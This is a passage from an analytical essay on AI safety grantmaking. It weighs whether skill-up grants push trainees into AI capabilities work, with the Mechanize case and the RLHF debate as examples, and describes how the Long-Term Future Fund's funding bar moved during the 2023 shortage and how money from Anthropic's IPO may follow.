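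MATS's 2025 survey doesn't settle the matter, because it did not separate safety from capabilities roles inside frontier companies. Its results are also hard to interpret. The cohort figures imply that about 81% of respondents were at a frontier company and 95% at an AI safety organisation, so at least three-quarters would have to be in both groups. The accompanying summary gives a lower range for safety organisations, 50% to 80% or more. In any case, where someone works is little evidence of spillover. Gabriel Wu, who led a student safety group at Harvard and attended an interpretability bootcamp, now works on alignment at OpenAI, but a funder that tracked only employers could not distinguish him from a colleague who trains larger models.

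There is even less evidence about skill-up grants. Neither Coefficient Giving nor BlueDot Impact appears to have published the share of its grantees who go into capabilities. Zhang acknowledged in 2023 that the Long-Term Future Fund had not tracked its harmful grants very well and could not list its ten worst, though it was working on this. People with individual grants may be more likely than MATS fellows to end up in capabilities, because they get less help finding a safety job, or less likely, because fewer of them meet frontier companies' hiring standards.

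Even a reliable ratio of eight alumni in safety to one in capabilities would not show how many people a programme had moved into each field. If none of these nine would have worked in either field without the programme, a year of capabilities work would have to do at least eight times as much harm as a year of safety work does good for the spillover to cancel the benefit. If six of the eight would have entered safety anyway, the programme added only two safety researchers, and capabilities work would have to do only twice as much harm. If the ninth person would have worked in capabilities anyway, the programme caused no spillover by this route.

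### The founding of Mechanize

The best-known recent case of people moving from safety-funded work to capabilities involves Epoch AI. In its founding announcement, Epoch said it would support AI strategy and improve forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch AI worldview investigations* lists grants of about $2.0 million and $6.9 million for Epoch's general support. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* records a further February 2025 grant of $4.1 million over two years from Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI.

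About two months later, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, left with his colleagues Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil to start Mechanize. The company planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data so that AI systems could learn to do people's jobs. Its stated aim was "the full automation of the economy". According to Fortune, Besiroglu expected wages to rise because people would be more valuable in the roles that AI could not fill.

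Within 16 months, Google was in talks with Mechanize about a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026). Under the proposed terms, Google would hire some of the staff and license the technology non-exclusively, according to *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (Infobae, 2026). Google wanted the deal to improve its coding models. *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (IT之家, 2026) reported that Google had completed the deal for Mechanize's staff by 12 September 2026, and Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed that he had joined Google DeepMind in August.

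Some critics accused the founders of using safety money to build a capabilities company. Barnett replied that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI down, that Mechanize had separate funding, and that it did not plan to make meaningful use of tools or data from his earlier jobs. He also thought it absurd that a past donor's views should bind an employee forever. One critic answered that the duty could be temporary, like the limits some government officials face on their next job. Another, who was more concerned about trust than money, argued that forecasting organisations need people who doubt the risks as well as people who fear them, and that colleagues will share less if they expect the doubters to leave and profit from what they learned.

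Barnett seems to have the stronger argument about the money, since the critics produced no evidence that Mechanize had used Epoch's work. Their point about trust is harder to dismiss, but a funder that responds by supporting only people who agree with it will get worse forecasts.

Mechanize is weak evidence about skill-up grants in particular. Open Philanthropy was paying for research on AI trends, and the founders were already capable researchers, not trainees who had failed to find a safety job and settled for something else. They believed faster automation would be good for people, and they had been sceptical of the usual arguments about AI risk for some time. Jaime Sevilla, who leads Epoch, wrote that he too had become more sceptical of the risk as he learned more.

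A single case also can't show how often spillover happens. Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, was another of the seven people on Epoch's founding team. Sevilla also pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of rapid AI progress, relied heavily on Epoch's work. Anyone who blames the funder for Mechanize should also give it some credit for Apollo and for Epoch's contribution to these forecasts.

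The case does show how much damage a rare outcome could do if capabilities work is harmful. Zhang argued in 2023 that the effects of grants probably vary enormously in both directions, so one unexpectedly bad grant could wipe out the good done by all the others. Suppose a year of capabilities work does as much harm as a year of safety work does good. A 35-person capabilities company that ran for three years would then cancel the gain from about 100 of the hypothetical $50,000 skill-up grants, if each grant adds one researcher-year of safety work. This assumes that none of the 35 would otherwise have done capabilities work, which is unlikely given their skills. But a company can also speed up capabilities work at other companies, as Mechanize presumably will if its methods improve Google's models.

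### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of safety research that helped capabilities. Safety researchers worked on it to make AI systems follow human intentions, but it also made language models much more useful as products.

Critics say this sped up the whole industry. They argue that an alignment team's work on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, made ChatGPT arrive much sooner, and that ChatGPT then pushed Google to compete harder and drew billions of dollars into AI. Chan thought the people who made language models commercially viable in this way had not done a good thing, though he was unsure how much difference they had made. Zhang had similar but milder concerns about Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model learns from a written set of principles.

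One researcher who had done early work on human feedback accepted that almost any research that makes models more reliable or honest also makes them easier to sell, but thought the effect on progress was small. They attributed much of the excitement about ChatGPT to OpenAI's decision to offer it free to the public. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research without attracting attention. On this view, people who worry about a race should object to companies deliberately creating hype rather than to the research.

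The defender also made a numerical argument, which they called rough. If 10% of researchers worked on safety and took no care to avoid spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. An extra 10% working on capabilities would speed it up by perhaps only 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends heavily on computing power. A safety researcher would therefore speed up progress less than a third as much as a capabilities researcher.

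Chan's estimate is lower. He thought research was probably ten times as effective at advancing a goal when that was its purpose as when it did so by accident. He also argued that nearly all the capabilities advances made in the name of AI safety came from people who were trying to make AI more powerful. He gave OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model, as one example, and the defender of human feedback made the same point about it.

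Both estimates are guesses, but they can go into the calculation for the hypothetical skill-up grant. The grant's break-even ratio of harm to good was 4 when the calculation counted only the chance of a capabilities job. The ratio falls to about 2.9 if the safety work also advances capabilities a tenth as much as deliberate capabilities work would, and to about 1.7 if it advances them a third as much. An experienced researcher's project causes this kind of spillover too, so the spillover is a reason to choose topics carefully but hardly a reason to prefer direct work to training.

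Others thought that the defender underrated safety researchers. One argued that some of the field's best ideas come from people worried about AI, and that interpretability might be the next to help capabilities by inspiring better designs. Another replied that they could not name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability research. This exchange was soon after ChatGPT's release, so it is weak evidence about interpretability today.

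One commenter on Bergal's essay raised a more fundamental objection, suggesting that safety techniques that work on today's models but fail on much more powerful ones may mainly let companies deploy stronger systems sooner. On this view, a good deal of successful safety research counts as capabilities work, including much of what technical trainees learn to do. Researchers who do this work would answer that methods for later systems have to build on earlier ones. Surveys of alumni can't settle this disagreement.

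### Do safety staff strengthen AI companies?

Habryka told the donor who feared that AI safety was a front for capabilities that he thought this was unlikely. But he found it plausible that capabilities companies and people connected to effective altruism had captured the field and used it mainly to increase their own influence. He called this "regulatory capture", which is when an industry gains control of the body that should oversee it. He thought people's beliefs about risk were skewed because they were making billions of dollars from AI and feared that people they disliked would control it.

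He had a similar worry about Anthropic when he explained the closure of the Lightcone offices, a shared workspace for people in the field. He feared that the company's plan amounted to doing a lot of capabilities research to have "a seat at the table", and then being more careful than its rivals. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay about safety jobs at leading AI companies, quotes him on this and goes further, arguing that even safety researchers at these companies do more harm than good.

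If that is right, a grant that succeeds in placing a trainee on a company's safety team can still speed up capabilities, because the team's reputation helps the company recruit engineers who would have hesitated to work there. Suppose ten safety researchers attract one such engineer. The spillover per safety researcher would be about the same as under Chan's estimate for research, but only if the engineer would otherwise have stayed out of capabilities work. An engineer who would have joined a rival adds little to the industry's total capabilities work.

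80,000 Hours, whose job board includes roles at these companies, disagreed with the essay. It thinks working at one, sometimes even outside safety, can be the best career step for some of its readers. Another reader of the essay objected that, if it were right, AI companies should presumably invest less in safety, which they found hard to believe without much stronger arguments. The reader added that safety staff get access to the best models, help the company learn to handle risks and may influence their colleagues.

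These are good replies to the claim that all safety work at companies is harmful, but they don't fully answer Habryka, who was worried about how money and ambition affect people's judgement. Fellows in one MATS cohort named Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as the three places where they most wanted to work, which suggests he may have a point. But the fellows could have had reasons other than money and ambition. Many of them did interpretability research, and some kinds of alignment research need direct access to frontier models. Experienced colleagues at the companies can also teach them engineering.

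In 2026 Habryka said he could predict with fairly high confidence which kinds of capacity building would do good and which would do harm. He thought the biggest problem was that some programmes undermine what others have achieved. His test, by which even a safety job at a frontier company might count against a grant, favours programmes that send people to places where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By that test, a grant for a policy researcher at an independent institute looks better than one for an engineer who hopes to join a frontier company, even if both end up in safety.

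### Bergal on the harm from capacity building

In an appendix to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal writes that programmes can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas to a wide audience, putting off people who would have been sympathetic, or giving influence to people who make the field worse. She thinks these harms are real but that the benefits have substantially outweighed them. Her best guess is that groups focused on global catastrophic risks have done a lot of good overall, even counting the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to such causes whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed.

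The appendix does not discuss capabilities spillover in detail, but readers raised it in the comments. One argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all products of capacity building in a loose sense, and that if they are counted, the work has probably done far more harm than good so far. Zhang wrote in 2023 that DeepMind's founders were concerned about safety, and that the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced two of them to Peter Thiel, their first funder.

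Habryka thought the conclusion was plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who blames the field for these companies must also credit it for its long public record of worrying about AI and trying to help others make sense of it. In a reply that appears to be Bergal's, she agreed and went further, arguing that without the movement the world might have gained a little time but would have faced the same risks with less understanding and less useful preparation. Because so much money and interest now come into AI from elsewhere, she expects future acceleration from capacity building to be much smaller than any in the past. For most programmes, she thinks the ratio of people added to the field to capabilities acceleration will look "extremely favorable".

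Bergal's point about the future seems right for ordinary recruits. One introduction to an investor can change the course of a field with few people and little money, but AI is no longer such a field. Her point is less reassuring about founders, since three people started Mechanize in 2025, when AI was already a huge industry. Bergal is also not a neutral judge, because her team funds the programmes in question.

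### How much does one more person add?

There seems to be no reliable public count of people doing capabilities work, partly because companies don't say how many of their staff build models. The number of trainees is easier to estimate. MATS takes about 120 fellows per cohort, so three cohorts a year would train about 360. If one in nine went into capabilities, matching the ratio of eight to one, that would be about 40 people a year.

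| Assumed number of capabilities researchers | Increase from 40 recruits | Resulting speed-up, if 10% more people means 3% faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2% | 0.6%, or about two days a year |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.12%, or about half a day a year |

These figures overstate the effect of one year's fellows, because some of the 40 would have done capabilities work anyway, but they understate the effect over several years if each cohort stays in the industry. At the same ratio, BlueDot's 84 career transition grants would produce about nine capabilities researchers.

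The other 320 fellows matter much more to safety, because it is a much smaller field. A commenter on Bergal's essay illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers then falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter thought the share of trainees who go into capabilities was actually far lower than half.

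In a comment that appears to be his, Kidd now guesses that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, though he doesn't think a figure of ten is crazy. If the figure is 100, and eight alumni work in safety for each one in capabilities, the spillover would cancel only about 0.1% of the benefit. He gives no reasons for the higher number, and as a leader of MATS he has an interest in the answer.

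A higher ratio of safety to capabilities researchers also helps only if safety work can catch up. If the hardest safety problems take a fixed number of years to solve, however many people work on them, then bringing powerful AI forward by even a few days is a loss. This assumption is extreme, but it explains why some people are not persuaded by headcount comparisons.

AI systems that write code and do research could raise or lower how much one more person speeds up capabilities. A newcomer who can build standard machine-learning software adds less to a capabilities team when AI agents can do the same task, and computing power may then limit progress more than the number of engineers does. But someone who can direct many agents well may achieve what a whole team used to, and someone who improves the agents themselves, which is roughly what Mechanize set out to do, speeds up everyone who uses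 them.

Automation therefore probably reduces the spillover from an average trainee and raises it for a few exceptional ones. It also affects the benefit. If AI halves what a trainee adds to both safety and capabilities, the grant is worth half as much, but the point at which it does net harm stays the same. If AI halves only the contribution to capabilities, perhaps because companies automate their own work first, that point doubles. It could instead fall if companies give each researcher far more computing power than a safety nonprofit can afford.

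### What funders can do

Funders already take some steps that could limit spillover, although none appears to have been tested for that purpose.

Funders and training programs can ask applicants why they want to do the work. Coefficient Giving looks for people who have thought hard about catastrophic risks, and MATS asked all applicants for its summer 2026 cohort about their motivation. Such questions probably screen out people who know little about safety, but they are less likely to stop someone who has learned the expected answers. For technical applicants, other qualities may also count for more than motivation. In MATS's empirical track, the score that decided who reached the final stage was 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills, with no separate weight for motivation. Mentors then made their own choices, and some may have cared a great deal about motivation.

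The Mechanize case shows both the use and the limits of such questions. Barnett had been open about his doubts, so a funder could have asked about them. But Sevilla changed his mind over several years of research, so no interview at the start could have revealed his later views. Rejecting everyone with doubts would also remove people who might notice when the field is wrong.

A funder can rely less on what applicants say by choosing which skills to fund. A pretraining team has much more use for someone who can train large models efficiently than for someone who knows AI policy. Funders already pay for policy and theory as well as engineering, though mostly because those fields need people, not to limit spillover. Within technical work, a funder can look at what a project is likely to improve. In the debate about human feedback, one researcher split "truthfulness" into accuracy, which makes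 a model more capable, and honesty and calibration, which make its answers match its beliefs and its confidence. A trainee who studies honesty still learns machine learning, but the results should help capabilities less than work on accuracy would. However, safety organisations need engineers too, so a funder that avoided every skill useful to AI companies would train few people those organisations could hire.

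The Long-Term Future Fund left such judgements to its managers. Zhang said that they were aware of the risk and flagged grants that worried them, and Habryka tried hard to counteract it in his own evaluations. But by then he was handling only a small minority of the fund's applications. If a funder relies on a few people to watch for this risk, it loses that safeguard when they are busy or leave.

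Paying in stages lets a funder stop if someone loses interest in safety. BlueDot's weekly updates and check-ins are part of such a system. The MATS extension, which supports some fellows after the main programme, also lets the organisers decide a second time whom to support. But short-term funding makes life less secure, and the people Chan knew were applying for capabilities jobs partly because they wanted stability. A funder could reduce this problem by promising the second payment in advance, on clear conditions, so the recipient doesn't have to look for other work in the meantime.

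Money for the gap between training and a job addresses Chan's concern more directly. In 2024 the MATS extension supported 36 fellows, and MATS reported that within five months of the programme 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. These are good results, but MATS had chosen the fellows for the extension, and many might have found safety work without it. Measuring the extension's effect would require comparing them with similar fellows who did not get it, including how many in each group took capabilities jobs. Bridge funding also only delays the problem if no safety job follows.

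Funders could also attach conditions about trainees' later employment. One participant in the Mechanize debate compared these to the temporary restrictions on former government officials, but noted that the AI safety community generally cannot impose legally binding ones. An informal promise to stay out of capabilities work for a year or two might deter opportunists. But trainees without a job offer in safety would have to turn down paid work to keep the promise, so it would be fairer if the funder helped with their living costs.

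Funders need to track where grantees go to work to tell which of the other measures help, though tracking alone would not prevent spillover. MATS does this to some extent, while BlueDot asks for little once a grant has ended. A useful record would include the person's team as well as their employer, what they say they would have done without the grant, and where they work two or three years later. It would also cover people who stop answering emails, since many of their jobs are public information. Moves into capabilities work seem to be rare, so a single funder with 84 grants would see only a handful. Funders would need to combine their records to learn whether bridge money or a stricter choice of skills makes such moves less common.

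## How does the bar move with the money available?

Whether an application succeeds depends partly on how much money the funder has. A typical early-career application to the Long-Term Future Fund would have been just above the funding bar in the autumn of 2022, but well below it within a year.

### How the fund set its bar

The fund's bar was a minimum average score on its scale from −5 to +5. In principle, a funder can rank all its applications and pay for them in order until the money runs out. The score of the last grant it can afford is then the bar. But the fund received applications all year, so it presumably had to choose a threshold that would use up roughly the money it expected. The Long-Term Future Fund gave three thresholds for the period up to August 2023:

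| Period | Threshold | Matching budget for six months | A typical early-career application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | $7.5 million | Just above |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | $5 million | A bit below |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | Between $1 million and $5 million | Well below |

The budgets assume the same number and quality of applications as in 2023, when both were higher than before. The fund never spent $7.5 million in six months while its threshold was 2.0.

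Raising the bar by half a point excludes many grants. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund at the time, calculated that the bar of 2.5 set at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. In the summer of 2023 the fund put on hold roughly the lowest-scoring 40% of the grants that cleared its bar, which seems to be how the bar reached 2.9. So of every 100 grants the fund would have made in mid-2022, about 72 would have passed at 2.5 and about 43 at 2.9.

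These figures are rough because the scores were precise only near the funding threshold at the time. A score of 2.2 from early 2022 probably reflects some thought, whereas a 2.2 from August 2023 may mean little more than "no".

### What each budget would have bought

Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, ranked six months of real applications by score and calculated the cost of funding every application above each possible threshold. He and Linchuan Zhang then picked applications at random from each budget range and based the fund's list of fictional grants on them. Each row below gives examples that the fund would probably pay for with that budget but not with the next smaller one.

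| Budget for six months | Training and career changes | Other grants |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | None | A senior contractor at a safety organisation ($40,000); a year of research by a highly recommended computer science PhD ($55,000) |
| $1 million | A physics PhD student moving into AI safety ($7,500); a former research manager exploring independent research ($32,000) | A year of interpretability research ($120,000); advice to a US think tank ($50,000) |
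| $5 million | A cybersecurity PhD learning about AI safety while doing research ($50 an hour) | A recent graduate's research with a senior researcher ($75,000); a paper on antitrust law ($2,500) |
| $7.5 million | A computer scientist changing direction after a training grant without substantial results ($85,000); a project management workshop for staff of existing organisations ($10,000) | Human evaluations for a study of language models ($11,000) |
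| $10 million | Master's degrees in philosophy ($12,000) and in conflict and security ($75,000); more research and training for a junior software engineer ($40,000) | Travel to present a paper that the managers did not think particularly impactful ($2,000) |

The managers called the smallest budget unrealistic, since many of them would have quit if they had only $100,000 to give away.

Some training is still funded when money is short. The physics student ranks above a paper on antitrust law and a study of language models, both of which are direct work. Training seems more common towards the bottom of the list, but with only three to five examples per budget, that could easily be chance.

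The physics student ranks high in large part because the stipend is small. In the earlier invented example, the experienced researcher's project cost about $76,000 per researcher-year. A $7,500 stipend matches that cost per researcher-year if it raises the student's chance of a five-year safety career by 2 percentage points. An $85,000 grant would have to raise the chance by about 22 points, or less if the work done during the grant also had value.

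Another disadvantage for the $85,000 applicant was that the fund had already paid for them to learn about machine-learning safety, and little had come of it. They now wanted to move into agent foundations, the theoretical study of systems that pursue goals. Their record gave the fund some evidence that they would not turn out to be excellent, whereas an untested beginner still might.

In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), fund manager Daniel Eth wrote that the main expected benefit of funding many early-career people is the chance that they prove surprisingly good at alignment research, rather than the work they do during the grant. He had in mind a student or recent graduate of a leading university with some interest in the field and above-average, but not exceptional, ability.

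When the bar is high, applicants need better evidence of promise, and most beginners have little. Weak applications of every kind fail, but training grants probably fall more than research grants because fewer training applicants can show what they can do. Those who can may still get money. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards a master's degree in computer science at Stanford, where he worked on technical AI governance. That grant started in September 2023, in the middle of the shortage, although the managers may have approved it earlier. The fund would have needed a larger budget than it had ever had to support the fictional degree in conflict and security.

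### The shortage of 2023

Donations fell after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and technology shares lost value. Meanwhile, applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The fund spent about $1 million a month that spring, but by summer individual donors were giving it only about $100,000 a month. On 3 July it had just under $1 million left.

Open Philanthropy, which had provided about 40% of the fund's money in 2022, also replaced its fixed grants with an offer to add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. Both organisations wanted the fund to be more independent, partly so that people running small projects could disagree with Open Philanthropy without fearing for their funding.

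Linch (2023), the appeal that Zhang wrote with Parikh, shows how the fund arrived at its request for $2.7 million. Bergal had looked at funding gaps across the field and estimated that the fund should ideally spend $1 million a month, at the 2.5 threshold. With a share of running costs, that came to $6.2 million over six months. Donors would probably give $700,000 anyway, which matching would turn into $2.1 million, leaving $4.1 million to raise. The next $1.05 million in donations would become $3.15 million and exhaust the match. The last $950,000 would have to come from unmatched donations, so the fund needed about $2 million on top of the $700,000 it expected.

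While they waited for money, the managers held on to grants that were above the old bar but below the new one, and tried to refer them to other funders. Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated that only about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants had applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes, and it had no open applications for direct work on AI safety at the time. Zhang said the fund had tried to match Open Philanthropy's bar in 2021 and 2022, but expected its own marginal grants to be noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's by the summer of 2023. Some applicants were therefore probably good enough for Open Philanthropy but got nothing from either funder.

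By mid-September the fund had received $3.3 million, enough to spend about $550,000 a month. Linch estimated that this would cover everything in the $1 million tier and about half of the $5 million tier. Donors had used up the rest of the match by 21 December.

### Was a grant worth more during the shortage?

Parikh guessed that $100 given at the height of the shortage would be as useful as $140 three months later, or about $350 six months later, once matching had ended. He had unusually good applications and unusually little money, and he expected larger donors to arrive later in the year.

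One donor found the numbers implausible. A 40% gain in three months is 160% a year even without compounding, and the donor doubted that any recipient would rather have $10,000 now than $14,000 three months later. Most of the grants were stipends for 6 to 12 months, so the fund could pay half upfront and the rest when more money came in. The donor would rather support 14 researchers this way than 10 paid in full upfront.

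Eth answered that the 40% was about when extra money arrived, not about giving the same people larger grants. Extra money during the shortage would pay for better applications than it would a few months later, when Parikh expected the bar to be lower. The managers also thought three-month instalments would drive people away, because independent research was already hard on a 12-month grant. With less security, many grantees would spend much of their time looking for jobs or leave for companies and universities, and project leaders would struggle to hire staff.

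These are good reasons to pay upfront, but they don't establish the 40% figure. It depends on how much money and how many good applications the fund would have three months later, and as the donor pointed out, the next applicants might be just as good and money just as tight. Zhang was not sure he agreed with Parikh's numbers either. He was mainly comparing money the fund could count on with money a donor might privately be thinking of giving.

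After accounting for matching, Parikh's six-month figure implies that a dollar spent at once was worth only about 17% more than one spent six months later. Matching turned $100 into $300, whereas $350 given after the match ended would stay $350. A 17% premium after six months is hard to reconcile with a 40% premium after three, unless he expected money to become scarce again when the match ended. Any premium probably shrank within weeks, because the appeal brought in money.

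Some applicants for skill-up grants lose more by waiting than others. An employed software engineer can start training three months later and lose little beyond that time, but someone who has just finished a fellowship may have research under way and no salary. Oliver Habryka called the backlog of MATS applications highly time-sensitive, and a funder short of money could reasonably fund recent fellows first and ask the engineer to wait.

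### What was marginal after the shortage

In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published ten fictional examples of applications it had narrowly rejected. One came from a software engineer with seven years at prominent technology companies, who wanted $50,000 for six months to do interpretability experiments on a Go-playing program, take courses and prepare for job interviews. Another applicant, with less than three years' experience, asked for $40,000 to explore AI governance in Washington and apply for jobs. Most of the rest asked for between $7,000 and $130,000 to do research or write reports, so both training and direct work were falling just short of the same bar.

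Parikh saw no sharp drop in quality around the bar, and said that grants just above it looked much like these. The field would therefore have lost little from each extra grant rejected under a slightly higher bar, although even a small change in the bar could affect many applicants.

One reader asked whether the fund ever offered less than an applicant requested. Paying 80% of the request for the same work would raise the grant's value per dollar by a quarter, perhaps enough to clear the bar. Parikh replied that the fund did this fairly regularly, but that applicants' other options often made a 20% cut unattractive. The engineer's $50,000 was already half his former pay, which implies he had earned about $200,000 a year.

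A later list from the Long-Term Future Fund gives nine examples of grants that it had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. The list is undated, but it probably describes decisions made in 2024, since it refers to the November 2023 list and a copy existed by 4 December 2024. Hardly any of the examples involve beginners. They include $60,000 for a published researcher to study deception in language models, $25,000 for an international lawyer to finish a book, and $6,000 for someone with a full-time job in industry to do interpretability research at weekends. Two are for doctoral research by people who had already published or worked on national policy. The closest to ordinary training is $50,000 for an organisation that runs workshops and courses in South-East Asia.

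The list suggests that a published researcher could by then be a borderline case, but it is weak evidence that the bar had risen beyond the reach of newcomers. Cheap grants to promising beginners could have been well above the bar, as the physics student's was, and so not on a list of borderline cases. Beginners may also have been applying to other funders or joining fellowships. The managers wrote the list partly to attract donors, so they may have favoured impressive applicants, and they did not say which examples had passed.

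### Why the fund did not save for bad years

A reserve built up in good years would have kept the bar steadier. The fund spread its spending over several months, but generally not over several years. After a windfall it would look for more applications and lower its bar, and after a poor year it would raise the bar or refer people elsewhere.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave three reasons for not saving money for later years. Its managers were not experts on how much the field should spend in different years, and thought donors should decide that by giving when the fund looked like the best use of their money. Savings would mostly have sat in a bank account, whereas individuals and large foundations could invest more aggressively. Donors had also objected when funds were slow to pay out money. The managers said they might reconsider the policy if they ever raised $10 million for six months.

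These reasons make sense for donors but don't account for how saving could improve the quality of grants. Suppose the fund had $7.5 million for one half-year and $2.5 million for the next, with similar applicants in both. If it carried over $2.5 million, it would give up grants like the one to the computer scientist whose earlier training had gone badly, but it could afford more grants like the recent graduate's work with a senior researcher, which the managers themselves ranked higher.

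Applicants also suffer when the bar moves. If an engineer had asked in October 2022 how good an application had to be, the answer would soon have been out of date. Someone who left a job for a one-year grant at the 2.0 threshold in September 2022 might have had to meet a threshold of 2.9 to renew it a year later. Some grantees would have improved enough, but others would have been left with their training unfinished. They might then have found a company job attractive, and Lawrence Chan feared that the funding shortage was also pushing people who were already employable towards such jobs.

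Decisions also slowed. Holding and referring grants took time, and Eth thought managers deliberated longer because they were choosing between better applications. One person who had applied at the end of April wrote about four months later that they had heard nothing, despite sending two emails. Parikh apologised for the delay. Such waits make it hard for applicants to hand in notice, sign a lease or turn down another offer.

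Zhang told rejected applicants that the fund's decisions were noisy and that they could reasonably continue in their own time or apply elsewhere. He also suggested earning money to donate, and asked them not to take capabilities jobs at frontier companies. Zhang and his colleagues were also asked how much extra money in 2028 would be worth as much as one more safety researcher starting in 2023, a question relevant to people choosing between donating and research. Eth answered $1 million to $2 million for someone just good enough to fund. He assumed that such a researcher costs $100,000 a year. At a 10% discount rate, paying that forever is equivalent to paying $1 million at once, or about $1.6 million five years later.

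Eth warned that a new billionaire donor could make money much less valuable by 2028. By 2026 money was plentiful again, so an engineer who had saved money instead of retraining might have prepared for a shortage that had already ended. Funders' bars also didn't all move at the same time. In spring 2025 the EA Infrastructure Fund, another part of EA Funds, had already raised its bar and was asking for donations to avoid raising it further (EAIF 2025).

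### The limit that does not move

However much money it raised, the fund would never pay for a project that it expected to do net harm. This limit is separate from the bar, which moves with the budget. A grant just below the bar may do a lot of good, and the fund turns it down only because other grants would do more.

A low bar brings some skill-up grants closer to this limit. These grants can do harm if they send people into capabilities work, which was Zhang's worry, whereas a research project with no spillover can become less useful without ever doing harm.

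The invented $50,000 grant raised the chance of a five-year safety career by 20 percentage points and that of a five-year capabilities career by 5. Suppose that a year of capabilities work does exactly as much harm as a year of safety work does good. Suppose also that the funder works its way down to applicants whom the grant is less likely to bring into safety, while the effect on capabilities careers stays at 5 points:

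| Rise in the chance of a safety career | Net gain in researcher-years | Cost per net researcher-year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.75 | $67,000 |
| 10 points | 0.25 | $200,000 |
| 5 points | 0 | No gain at any price |
| 2 points | −0.15 | Net harm |

A funder that can afford $100,000 per net researcher-year would make only the 20-point grant. If its budget grew enough to pay $200,000, it would also make the 10-point grant. The 5-point grant would not be worth making at any budget.

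This assumes that weaker applicants are just as useful to capabilities teams, which is often wrong. Someone who learns too little to get a safety job may also learn too little to build frontier models. If the grant raised the chance of a safety career by 10 points and that of a capabilities career by only 2.5, the net gain would halve to 0.375, but capabilities work would still cancel the benefit only if it did four times as much harm as safety work does good. Near the bottom of the list, a weak student is therefore more likely to waste the money than to do harm with it, and the grants to worry about are those to good programmers with little interest in safety.

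The harm done by capabilities work also affects how close the limit is. Ryan Kidd estimated in 2023 that a year of capabilities work does at most a fifth as much harm as a year of safety work does good. A 5-point rise in the chance of a capabilities career would then cancel at most a 1-point rise in the chance of a safety career, and a funder would normally reject a grant as a waste of money well before its effect on safety careers fell that low. At the break-even ratio of four, even the 20-point grant does no net good.

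Errors in the funder's estimates matter more near the limit. If its estimates of net gain have a standard error of 0.5 researcher-years, a grant with an estimated gain of 0.75 has about a 7% chance of doing net harm, and one with an estimated gain of 0.25 has about a 31% chance. Both pass the fund's rule, which concerns the expected effect, so a funder that lowers its bar should expect more of its grants to do harm even if it never knowingly breaks the rule.

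A funder with money left over can spend it on something other than the next-best applications. The Long-Term Future Fund said that if it raised $10 million for six months, it might start projects of its own that it thought would do more good than the remaining applications.

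## What limits skill-up grants when money is plentiful?

In 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, had more money than its staff could carefully give away. It expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and it was advising dozens of other donors. Its capacity-building team had given away more than $150 million in 2025. Skill-up grants use little of this money. BlueDot Impact has awarded $5.3 million in career transition grants, about half a percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026.

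Even when money is plentiful, a promising beginner can go unfunded. The funder may have nobody free to read the application, may doubt that anyone will supervise or employ the person afterwards, or may suspect that the applicant is less able than they seem.

### How much of the new money has arrived?

Donors at AI companies may soon add far more funding. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the gifts that could follow. The estimates below use slightly different share prices.

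| Source | Estimated value | What delays it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The company has announced no timetable for payments |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $53 billion | It depends on the employees' gifts |
| The founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | They cannot sell most shares for up to a year, and can revoke the pledge |

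Very little of this has reached charities. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. However, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, so some donations may already have come from that sale.

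AI safety will get only part of the total. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has suggested the labour market as one use for its fund and will keep much of its safety research inside the company. Its staff may be more interested in outside safety work. Transformer found that nearly 30 had registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco.

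Some safety organisations will also refuse the money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no donations from AI companies or their executives, to stay impartial. If other independent employers adopt similar rules, donors from AI companies could pay for many more trainees but few of the independent jobs that trainees might want.

### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

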